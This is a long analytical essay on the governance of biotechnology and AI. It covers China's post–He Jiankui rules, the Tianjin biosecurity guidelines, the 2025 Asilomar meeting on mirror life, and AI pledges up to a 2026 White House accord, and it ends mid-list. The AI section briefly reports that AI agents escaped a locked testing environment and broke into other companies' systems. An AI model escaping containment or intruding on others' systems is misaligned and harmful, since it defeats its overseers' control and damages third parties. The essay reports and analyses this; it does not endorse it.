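In 2023 four ministries extended ethics review from biomedical research to other life sciences involving people, and added detail on consent and penalties. The South China Morning Post's *China's new bioethics guideline 'most comprehensive' since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal* reports that analysts welcomed the change but thought the lack of an open academic culture remained a weakness. Without such a culture, junior members of ethics committees may be afraid to object, which makes review less effective.

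A national ethics committee set up by the government after the scandal issued guidelines on genome editing in July 2024. *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing* (Wang, 2024) reports that they describe any clinical research on germline editing as "irresponsible and not permitted". The guidelines then set out when this might change. Zhang (2024), in *China's ethics guidelines*, counts them as at least the fourth national ban in a few years. Her BioNews essay also highlights the wish to "leave an opening" for future clinical research. The government's position is therefore close to that of the 2015 summit, except that China backs it with a prison sentence.

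The latest change is the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2026. It governs trials of any new technique that works on human cells or molecules. Several of its rules correspond to failures in the Shenzhen trial.

| The trial of 2017–18 | The rule since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| A biophysicist with no medical licence ran it | The lead investigator must be a senior licensed physician based at the hospital |
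| It relied on one ethics approval, which provincial investigators found to be forged | Only top-grade hospitals may run trials, after separate scientific and ethics reviews, and must notify the national health department within five working days |
| The consent form was technical and left out known risks | The hospital must disclose the risks in terms participants understand, without undue inducement |
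| Nobody had clearly taken responsibility for the children's future health | The hospital must monitor participants afterwards and keep records permanently if the research involves offspring |

After its own committees approve a trial, the hospital notifies the department, which has the trial evaluated and must end it if the risks are serious. But the articles on notification do not require the hospital to wait for the result, so a committee inside the institution that wants to do the research still makes the first decision. Notification is also useful only if someone reads it. He Jiankui's entry in the trial registry was public, and it was a journalist who acted on it.

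The regulation counts implanting an edited embryo as clinical research, but another of its articles bars any technique the state prohibits. If the government lifted its ban, a procedure for such trials would already exist.

Ordinary people had little part in writing these rules, and patients' groups would have had little time to meet before comments closed. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that on 19 April 2026 the health commission published draft rules on approving new techniques for clinical use and took comments for six days. LexisNexis' *NHC Issues the Work Rules for the Approval of Clinical Translational Application* (2026) reports that the final rules took effect on 1 May.

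### Weak Chinese norms?

The case can be read as evidence that Chinese science had weak norms. The penalties were trivial, He Jiankui had generous local funding, and his university and the hospital both claimed to have known nothing. The official response was also secretive. Investigators published a short summary without documents, and the independent international inquiry his university had asked for did not take place.

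But he had also told many people abroad. Ryan Ferrell, his publicist, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. They included several prominent Americans:

- Michael Deem, his doctoral adviser at Rice, attended the first consent meeting. His lawyers later said he had not met the parents of the edited children.
- Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, advised against the experiment and urged him to get proper approval. After hearing of the pregnancy he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
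- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, told He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Choi and Marchione (2019), in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, report that he remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company.
- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who had helped write the 2017 American report, spent more than half an hour telling him that the plan was wrong, and assumed that he had given it up.

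Some Chinese scientists knew too. Yu Jun, a genome scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat in on the same consent meeting and later said he had paid little attention. Two sources told Science that He Jiankui had informed Pei Duanqing, who had helped write the 2015 statement and the 2017 report. Pei reportedly criticised the experiment strongly, but he did not make it public.

Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that some who knew said they kept silent because they were unsure of He Jiankui's intentions. That is believable for Porteus, but much less so for anyone who had heard of a pregnancy. Those who knew also had no obvious place to take their concerns. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, proposed creating one.

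A second argument is that Western scientists encouraged He Jiankui. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?*, point out that he cited the 2017 report to support his work. Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar, blames the habit of letting small groups of scientists set the limits and thinks the report failed to draw a clear red line. Richard Hynes, who helped write the report, replied that it was "straining the facts" to say it had licensed the experiment. He Jiankui ignored its criteria, and it had also called for government regulation. Alta Charo, who also helped write it, doubted that a moratorium would have stopped him.

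Charo is probably right that a clearer prohibition would not have stopped He Jiankui, who was already breaking his own country's rules. But it might have changed what the others did. Mello and Quake would have seen a plain violation rather than a colleague's poor judgement about vague conditions.

Scientists outside China also cross borders to avoid rules. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, went to Mexico to make a baby with DNA from three people because American rules did not allow the procedure. He later discussed opening a clinic in China with He Jiankui. The evidence best supports the view that the failure was shared. China did little to enforce its prohibition, and nobody in the international network was responsible for acting on its members' strong opinions.

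### Drafting the Tianjin guidelines

Meanwhile, scholars at Tianjin University were working on a code of conduct for biologists. China and Pakistan had submitted a model code to a 2016 conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, published by the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, describes how the university then revised the text with the partnership and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States. They kept in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. Scientists from 21 countries took part in the discussions.

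The result was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, completed in July 2021. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021) reproduces the ten principles:

1. Ethical standards: use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious ones.
2. Laws and norms: know and obey them, and help to improve them.
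3. Responsible conduct: prevent misconduct, and be aware that research might help someone make a weapon.
4. Research participants: protect the welfare of the people and animals studied.
5. Research process: identify and manage risks at every stage of a project.
6. Education: train staff at all levels, with regular ethics training for scientists.
7. Publication: balance the benefits of publishing results against the harm they might do.
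8. Public engagement: encourage public understanding, and answer concerns.
9. Institutions: monitor for misuse, and keep equipment and expertise from people who would do harm.
10. International cooperation: share good practice, and help others respond to threats.

The eighth principle treats the public mainly as people who need information. It asks scientists to correct misunderstandings and "maintain public trust", but it does not let citizens decide what to study. The critics of Asilomar object to this idea of engagement. Unlike the American Society for Microbiology's code, the principles contain no explicit duty to report misuse, and such a duty was the main thing missing in the case of He Jiankui.

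### Endorsement and use

Six members of the InterAcademy Partnership's steering committee, including Depei Liu of China, Krishan Lal of India and Masresha Fetene of Ethiopia, signed its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) for the guidelines. The partnership has more than 140 member academies, but endorsement did not require a vote by each of them. China then circulated the guidelines at the UN General Assembly and presented them to a meeting of the weapons treaty in Geneva. It is notable that American and Chinese institutions finished a joint text while Beijing and Washington were, as the South China Morning Post noted, arguing about the origins of COVID-19. The InterAcademy Partnership has also argued that the treaty's member states should endorse the guidelines.

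There is little evidence that anyone uses the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* suggests that institutions could use them to write or update their own codes. It would be easy to count the institutions that have done so, but nobody appears to have published a count, or tested whether scientists under such a code behave differently. When Greene and colleagues surveyed American researchers in early 2022, few had formal training on deliberate misuse. The guidelines were less than a year old, so the survey is weak evidence of their effect, but it does show how far American laboratories were from meeting the sixth principle, which calls for education and training.

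Wang, Song and Zhang (2021), of Tianjin University, present the guidelines as the work of the international scientific community. Asilomar's organisers would have had less justification for making the same claim about their rules.

| | Asilomar, 1975 | Tianjin guidelines, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A group of American biologists | A Chinese and Pakistani proposal |
| Main danger | Accidental escape from a laboratory | Deliberate misuse |
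| Content | Containment levels for particular experiments, and a few experiments to postpone | General principles |
| First means of enforcement | Conditions on US federal grants | None |

The Tianjin scholars addressed the subject that the Asilomar organisers had excluded, and more countries took part. They could agree partly because the text did not require anyone to stop an experiment or buy a safety cabinet. A much narrower group wrote the Asilomar rules, but biologists with federal grants had to follow them. If Chinese and American funders required grant recipients to follow a code based on the guidelines, the Tianjin text would bind laboratories to a comparable degree.

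Both documents are also the work of experts. Involving scientists from 21 countries gave more of the world's biologists a say in the agenda, but lab technicians and people living near laboratories had no more say in Tianjin than in California.

### Widening the genome-editing debate

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut founded, aims to change who asks the questions before anyone drafts rules. *Editorial Discretion*, the programme for its January 2024 meeting in Bangalore, came from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society and used He Jiankui to show how responsibility can be spread across countries. He faced pressure to found a company, to help families with HIV and to serve China's ambitions in biotechnology, and he sought approval from local committees and from experts around the world. The organisers asked whether researchers should be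 free to move to wherever oversight was loosest. They also warned that the patchwork of national rules could spread the values of scientifically stronger countries before others, including those in the Global South, could discuss them. A uniform rule would stop researchers from seeking out lenient countries, but it would solve the second problem only if poorer countries helped to write it.

The Observatory's summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025 ended with a call for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. According to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025), which closely follows the organisers' account, the charter should begin with human dignity and the common good, and should reconsider where research ought to stop. Scholars, religious thinkers and artists took part, and anyone could watch online for free. The agenda was wider than at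 the earlier summits in Washington, Hong Kong and London. But the host universities and the two main funders were American, and the organisers had already chosen dignity as the starting point. Governments would also have to adopt the charter before it could restrain a clinic.

Wider authorship will not always produce more cautious rules. In 2024 South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council issued new health research guidelines that list conditions for clinical research on heritable genome editing, including a compelling medical reason, strict oversight and long-term monitoring. China's guidelines of the same year rule out such research for now. Lawyers disagree about whether South Africa's National Health Act forbids heritable editing anyway, so the new guidelines did not clearly make it legal.

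South Africa has more people living with HIV than any other country. Its scientists and patients could reasonably value inherited resistance to infection more than Europeans would, without excusing what happened in Shenzhen. Yet the organisers of the 2015 summit pointed out that an edited gene would not stay within one country. If South Africa allowed such births, the children's descendants could live anywhere, and other governments would have had no say in the decision.

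## The 2025 Asilomar meeting and the warning about mirror life

The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology was held from 23 to 26 February 2025 on the grounds of the 1975 conference, three months before the Global Observatory's summit in Massachusetts. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University in Texas, organised it with Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, and the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. Like the summit's American hosts, they tried to bring in a broader group than had attended in 1975. Cobb, who attended as a contributor and observer, writes that 300 people came from six continents. They included biologists, social scientists, policymakers, journalists, activists and artists, as well as members of Indigenous peoples who wanted control over the genetic resources of their regions.

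### Who came and who paid

Cobb reports that a fifth of the guests were younger researchers, whom the organisers called "next-generation leaders". *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), an article for Rice's magazine, puts the group at 60, while *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (Kosmehl, 2025) puts it at 50. Kosmehl, who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, was one of them, but 60 fits Cobb's fraction better.

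The participants came from 25 countries, according to Making Science Public. The 1975 meeting had half as many people, from 16 countries. *The Future of Biotech Governance*, published by ICGEB, an intergovernmental research centre in Trieste, reports that 16 of the centre's member states had people at the 2025 meeting. A single participant was enough to add a country to either total, and most of the 300 probably worked in the United States. Kosmehl writes that many were born abroad but that most had trained and made their careers in American biotechnology. Margaret Karembu, who directs ISAAA AfriCenter in Nairobi, describes herself in an article for the organisation as one of "the few Africans" at the meeting.

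Much of the known funding was American. Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists the meeting as part of a series supported by a gift from Gordon Cain. Several Rice institutes also contributed, and one paid for six graduate students and four scholars from universities in the southern United States. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025), written just before the meeting, also names the drug company Amgen and the funder Schmidt Sciences as supporters. The organisers said that funders had "no direct influence" on the summit's design or aims. Stevens and Newman, board members of the Alliance for Humane Biotechnology, replied that scientists seldom think themselves open to influences that everyone recognises in public officials.

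Guests had to register, and the organisers turned some applicants away. As in 1975, they encouraged journalists to hold their stories until the meeting ended, and participants could declare any working discussion off the record. Members of the public could visit a historical exhibition in the chapel.

### Five themes

The organisers divided the programme into five themes, and participants could move between them.

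| Theme | Main subjects | Known chairs or facilitators |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research and biological weapons | Risky experiments, and a renewed condemnation of biological weapons | David Relman and Andrew Weber (United States) |
| AI and biotechnology | Misuse, access to data, intellectual property | Yana Bromberg, Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman (United States) |
| Synthetic cells | Cells built from molecular parts, including mirror life | Staff of the J. Craig Venter Institute (United States) |
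| Biotechnologies beyond conventional containment | Deliberate release | John Marken and Richard Murray (United States) |
| Framing biotechnology's future | Public involvement, equity and control | Jenny Molloy (ICGEB), as co-chair |

The 1975 organisers had kept biological weapons and ethics largely out of the discussion, but the 2025 meeting included both. This was mostly because of the 2025 organisers, who had studied the criticisms of the first conference and chose the themes before the guests arrived.

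Guests had more influence inside the themes. The organisers had planned four working groups on AI, for example, but only two formed. Karembu chaired a sub-theme on communication and community, so Kosmehl's complaint that people from the Global South had no part in organising or structuring the groups is too sweeping. But Molloy, whose employer is in Italy, is the only known theme chair who worked outside the United States.

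### The 27 entreaties

The 1975 participants voted on a single text, but those in 2025 drafted nearly 30, then spent about three months revising them and deciding which to support. The organisers published and archived any document that at least 10% of attendees, about 30 people, agreed to sign as authors or endorsers. They called the documents "entreaties", meaning earnest requests, so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. Campos announced in Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* that 27 had passed.

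The rule therefore kept out very few drafts. It helped minorities, since the next-generation leaders could have passed a document by themselves. It also means that a regulator reading an entreaty cannot tell whether the other 270 people agreed with it, ignored it or thought it foolish. Two entreaties on using genetic engineering in conservation, including the revival of extinct animals, only set out the arguments on each side.

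Several entreaties came from groups left out of the 1975 meeting. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) presents a video that members of the Indigenous biotechnologies track made together at a workshop. *Accessible Biotech Education* (Kiattisewee, Zolnier Sousa do Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) addresses access to training. Cobb reports that the broader entreaties, such as those on Indigenous biotechnology and responsible innovation, propose a different way of running the economy, with "a democratic and community-centered innovation ecosystem" based on community laboratories and alternative forms of ownership.

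Cobb also noticed that the entreaties had different audiences. Those on weapons, mirror life and releases into the environment are more detailed and implicitly aimed at leading scientists, funders and governments. Those on ownership and Indigenous biotechnology are mainly for like-minded researchers and activists. The newcomers' concerns were published, but mostly in documents that nobody with power had been asked to act on. David Kong of the MIT Media Lab co-authored both the stewardship video and the education entreaty, so these ideas were also published partly through an American university.

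The most detailed entreaty proposed tiers of access to biological AI models, inspired by biosafety levels, with stricter conditions for riskier models. The AI groups discussed a case that shows why such conditions would need enforcing. The developers of Evo 2, a model that predicts and generates DNA sequences, had left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user put the data back and posted the altered model online.

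The entreaties did not oblige their signatories to do anything. Making Science Public argues that this is the main difference from 1975, because the scientists' promise in the Asilomar statement gave a regulator something to enforce, while a request to somebody else does not. One entreaty comes closer to a promise. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, quotes its statement that some experiments should not be done and that there should be "red lines" which scientists will not cross, but the entreaty leaves those lines to be defined.

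Official bodies can still use a request they agree with. According to ICGEB, Molloy took key results to a Stanford workshop, run by the Hoover Institution with the OECD, to help develop the OECD's policy guidance. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, so African or Indonesian participants would have had to rely on her to represent them.

### The case against the meeting

By 24 February, the meeting's second day, 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed a statement rejecting it as "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain". GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend and been refused. The signatories wanted governments to regulate biotechnology on the precautionary principle, through regulators with political authority, independent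 finances and clear responsibilities. They also warned, in a passage quoted by CBAN, a Canadian network that signed, that regulators who become "cheerleaders" for a technology have lost their way.

The organisers did screen participants, but it is hard to say how much this distorted the meeting. They had invited some critics, and Kosmehl attended on a grant. Any conference with 300 places has to refuse people, so the refused scientists could have missed out for lack of space rather than been deliberately excluded. Clear public reasons for the refusals would have helped to settle this.

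Kosmehl's report from inside the meeting is more damaging. She found that participants commonly worried about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology, and that working groups could turn into discussions of how to lobby ministers. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When someone suggested refusing money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, another participant replied that there would be no projects left.

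She also followed a proposal for environmental safety levels, which would do for deliberately released organisms what biosafety levels do for laboratories. On the first day the group distinguished between farms and wild land. By the last day, participants wanted to drop "safety" from the name so that the framework would cover benefits as well. Cobb rated the effort more highly. He describes participants spending several hours on how to measure environmental risk, and one of them discovering that the US Environmental Protection Agency had no such framework.

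Kosmehl attended as a campaigner, which presumably influenced what stood out. Cobb enjoyed the meeting much more, but he also heard few if any people directly criticise the industry or its pursuit of profit.

### Accounts from outside the United States

Participants from elsewhere were generally more positive, and several of them did substantial work. Karembu's group concluded that developers, scientists and the media had shaped the public story of biotechnology far more than the people it was meant to benefit had. She then joined a group on how the Global North and South could have an equal say in biotechnology. It favoured global cooperation and fairer access, which few people would oppose, but nobody could enforce these aims.

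Her group on communication recommended improving science literacy, using simpler language, and involving beneficiaries at every stage of development. Involving beneficiaries would give them some influence over the agenda, but under the other two recommendations the public remains an audience, which is close to what Kosmehl complained about.

Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"* describes two more contributions. Wasim Sajjad, from Pakistan's National University of Medical Sciences, wrote a primer on biological weapons and helped a working group define red lines for research. Felix Moronta of ICGEB worked in a group on releasing engineered organisms for conservation, which wanted more Indigenous communities and conservation experts involved. Abugu (2025), a plant scientist who took her first degree in Nigeria and her doctorate in the United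 States, was a next-generation leader. She left convinced that engagement had to allow for dissent and that scientific jargon hides who gets to ask the questions.

Moronta and Karembu also wrote an article about the meeting, *The Spirit of Asilomar*, with co-authors based in India, Indonesia and the United States. It appeared in *Trends in Biotechnology* that August. Nobody from Kenya, India or Indonesia attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

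These accounts come from people who already work on biotechnology or promote it. ISAAA, the parent of Karembu's organisation, exists to help developing countries acquire engineered crops. According to Cobb, the activists at the meeting from Africa and South America supported genetically modified organisms, while those from Europe and the United States criticised them. If he is right, the Global South was represented mainly as a customer for the technology. He does not mention African opponents, such as the campaigners against Target Malaria. The Indigenous participants were an exception because they wanted to limit the use of their resources, but Kosmehl thought the meeting cast them as "owners of natural capital". She writes that Indigenous peoples typically call for strict regulation at the Convention on Biological Diversity.

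### What went undiscussed

Cobb lists several subjects that received little or no discussion:

- Genetic engineering of human beings, including embryo editing and embryo selection.
- Gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and the origins of COVID-19.
- Gene drives, although some of their critics were at the meeting.
- The Trump administration's cuts to science and to diversity programmes, which people mostly talked about over meals.

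The list needs some qualification. Bossu did find an entreaty on human genetic modification, though she calls it empty because it only asks for an international debate. The programme included the unresolved origins of the pandemic and the question of which policies could eliminate needlessly risky research. In *Spineless. Again*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of such research, quotes *Science*'s report of the meeting, according to which the participants reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens, AI, synthetic cells or engineered bacteria on farms. Some of them evidently discussed dangerous viruses but made little progress.

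Cobb says the organisers did not want these gaps and had explicitly highlighted gain-of-function research. In 1975, by contrast, the organisers themselves ruled out discussion of biological warfare. With 300 guests free to choose among parallel sessions, a difficult subject could go undiscussed because too few people wanted to argue about it.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life mostly uses one form of each. Natural proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed DNA. Nobody has made one, and scientists would have to build it from scratch because a single reversed protein would not fit the other parts of an ordinary cell.

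Mirror molecules on their own could be useful. Enzymes, the proteins that break down other molecules, work by fitting their targets closely, so a mirror-image drug could last longer in the body. The same property would make a whole mirror organism dangerous, for three reasons:

1. The immune system recognises bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and by cutting up their proteins. It might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium, which could then multiply in the body.
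2. Viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble infecting or digesting a mirror one.
3. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left or right form. A mirror bacterium might live on these outside a laboratory.

Much of the food in nature would be the wrong shape for a mirror bacterium, so it might grow slowly or die out, but nobody can safely test this outdoors. If it survived, it could infect people, animals and plants with few natural limits, and it would be even harder to recall than an engineered crop.

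### The warning and the meetings that followed

In December 2024, dozens of researchers warned in *Science* about the dangers of mirror life. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, also attended the 2025 Asilomar meeting. Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that the group had called for a moratorium. Adamala contrasted the 1975 debate, which was about combining the properties of existing organisms, with the prospect of making something that "doesn't exist in nature from scratch". GMWatch notes that some of the scientists who want a ban had worked on the technology themselves. They were giving up a possible line of research, which makes it hard to accuse them of self-interest.

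*Science* reported broad agreement at the meeting on drawing red lines around both mirror life and biological weapons, so Bossu's complaint that nobody suggested a moratorium on any technology seems too strong. Stevens and Newman also proved too pessimistic in doubting, before the meeting, that it would seriously consider stopping mirror life. The advance materials had mentioned a recommendation against making it, but gave more attention to how the research might proceed and how to govern it.

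The resulting entreaties were milder than a ban. Cobb summarises their position on mirror life as "rejecting the inevitability" of it. Kong (2025) recalls in *On Trust* that people had seen the meeting as a chance to agree to forgo mirror-life research. He concluded that the field needed trust most.

Wain-Hobson calls mirror life "an easy target". A group of top researchers had already made the case in *Science*, and the NIH had not defended the research in advance, as it had with altered flu viruses. The danger may also be a decade away. By contrast, virologists had by 2011 already made flu viruses that might start a pandemic, and those viruses were still in laboratory freezers. On his account, agreement was possible because hardly anybody had to give up a grant or a career. This criticism leaves out an advantage of acting early. A ban disrupts least before laboratories and companies depend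 on the work, so an easy target may be the right one to begin with.

In June 2025 Campos attended an international conference on the risks of mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. He had also reported on the Asilomar meeting at a workshop in Shenzhen with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on the ethics and governance of synthetic biology. Shenzhen has the world's largest public biofoundry, a facility for engineering organisms on a large scale. Agreement there would matter more than another American signature, because a laboratory in any country could make a mirror cell and the consequences could spread everywhere.

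### Whether the wider guest list mattered

Broader participation visibly changed the agenda. The meeting had an Indigenous track, a group on relations between the Global North and South, and entreaties on ownership that the biologists of 1975 would be unlikely to have written. The next-generation leaders provoked some of the most combative discussions, especially over equity and environmental protection.

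An effect on the outcome is much harder to find. Participants agreed most on mirror life, on which a smaller group of experts had settled the main argument two months earlier. Kosmehl writes that the discussion had taken place before the conference. The other area of agreement, biological weapons, was already the subject of a treaty.

A more varied group could still improve the next decision about mirror life, which is where to limit research. Banning work on every mirror molecule might deprive patients of a useful drug, while banning only the creation of complete cells might let laboratories come within a step of making them. Specialists can estimate how close each step comes to a living cell, but people in countries with weak health systems would have the least protection if the specialists were wrong. The entreaties give those people no vote on the limit and no way to enforce it. Research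 funders could enforce a limit immediately by refusing to pay for work beyond it, as the NIH did with its 1976 guidelines, but most funders with that power are in a few rich countries and China.

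## AI developers and the Asilomar model, 2017 to 2026

AI researchers borrowed the Asilomar format in January 2017, eight years before biologists returned to it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited people to the same conference grounds to agree on principles for AI. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies went further and, with the White House's encouragement, promised to have outsiders check their safety controls. None of these companies depends on a public funder that could enforce that promise the way the NIH could enforce its 1976 guidelines.

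### The 2017 conference on beneficial AI

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January and had more than 100 participants, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. They included AI researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and philosophers, a wider range of disciplines than in 1975. Attendance was just as restricted, however, and *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the Future of Life Institute's conferences as "invite-only".

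The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) called the meeting a sequel to the institute's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. All three of the centre's founders spoke at Asilomar, and colleagues from sister centres in Cambridge and Oxford also attended. Most participants named in early reports worked at American or British institutions. Every speaker and drafter at the 1975 Asilomar conference had also come from those two countries.

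The Future of Life Institute has described how the principles took shape, and Gizmodo Australia reported the final test:

1. The organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, listed the views they found on how to manage it, and condensed the overlaps into draft principles.
2. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and suggested changes.
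4. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the attendees agreed with it.

Participants in the 2017 Asilomar meeting had more influence over the wording of the principles than those in 1975, who voted on a single package. But at a meeting of 100 people, any eleven could remove a principle, which favours wording that few people object to. The biologists who met in 2025 instead published any statement that at least 10% of them would sign.

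The final list had twenty-three principles, grouped under research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Under one, development teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Under the last, anyone who builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should do so for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The principles include no way to check whether a company has complied.

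The Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatories to its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Just under a third, 1,797, were AI or robotics researchers, and the others included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The institute translated the principles into Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian, but not into Spanish, Arabic or Hindi. It considers the principles formative for later work on AI ethics.

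*Getting democracy wrong* (2024), which compares the Asilomar AI principles with the history of biotechnology, is much more critical. It argues that the process advanced longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, while restricting public engagement and strengthening industry's control over AI governance. The claim about public engagement is the easiest to support, since outsiders could sign the principles but not amend them. The claim about longtermism is only partly right, because two of the three groups of principles deal with present research and values. The principles gave companies no new powers, but they let executives endorse responsible conduct without accepting any duty that a regulator could enforce.

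### The letters of 2023

Two open letters followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the harms of language models, objected that the letter neglected people AI was already harming. No leading laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which did not commit them to any action.

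The signers of the Berg letter had promised to defer experiments that some of them wanted to do, whereas most signers of the March 2023 letter were asking other people to stop. Neither of the 2023 letters gave any particular country a role.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

The 2026 proposals came from inside the companies. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, increasingly test agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its agents had left a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

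A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Most of the companies named in reports were American, though Inherent Laboratories is based in London.

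More than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The workers did not themselves promise to slow down, and the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

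Other countries would thus take part in an effort that Washington had been asked to organise. OpenAI was more explicit about American leadership in a company statement, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in which it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". Asking Washington first was reasonable because it has authority over most of the companies concerned, but it also meant that any other government would join after the Americans had set the terms.

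### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the July break-ins suggested that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do enormous damage. He did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

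1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, examine how it trains models and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
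3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor has legal authority, while a company can ask an evaluator it has invited to leave. Amodei did call on governments to make other companies accept evaluators too.

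Under the plan, democracies would coordinate first and authoritarian states later, if at all. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Since the leading companies are American, the second step would mostly be an agreement among American firms. Countries that build no frontier models, including most democracies in the Global South, have no distinct role in the three steps, although Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

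Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

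The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were hostile to the slowdown. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei's support for chip restrictions makes that reading easy to understand, because China would be joining a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

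Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might suit it. This financial interest was public knowledge, unlike the universities' patent application before Asilomar, which makes the interest easier to allow for but does not remove it.

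### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signers as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and several others attended without signing. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

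- monitoring its models during training and use, including to make sure they do not break into other people's systems;
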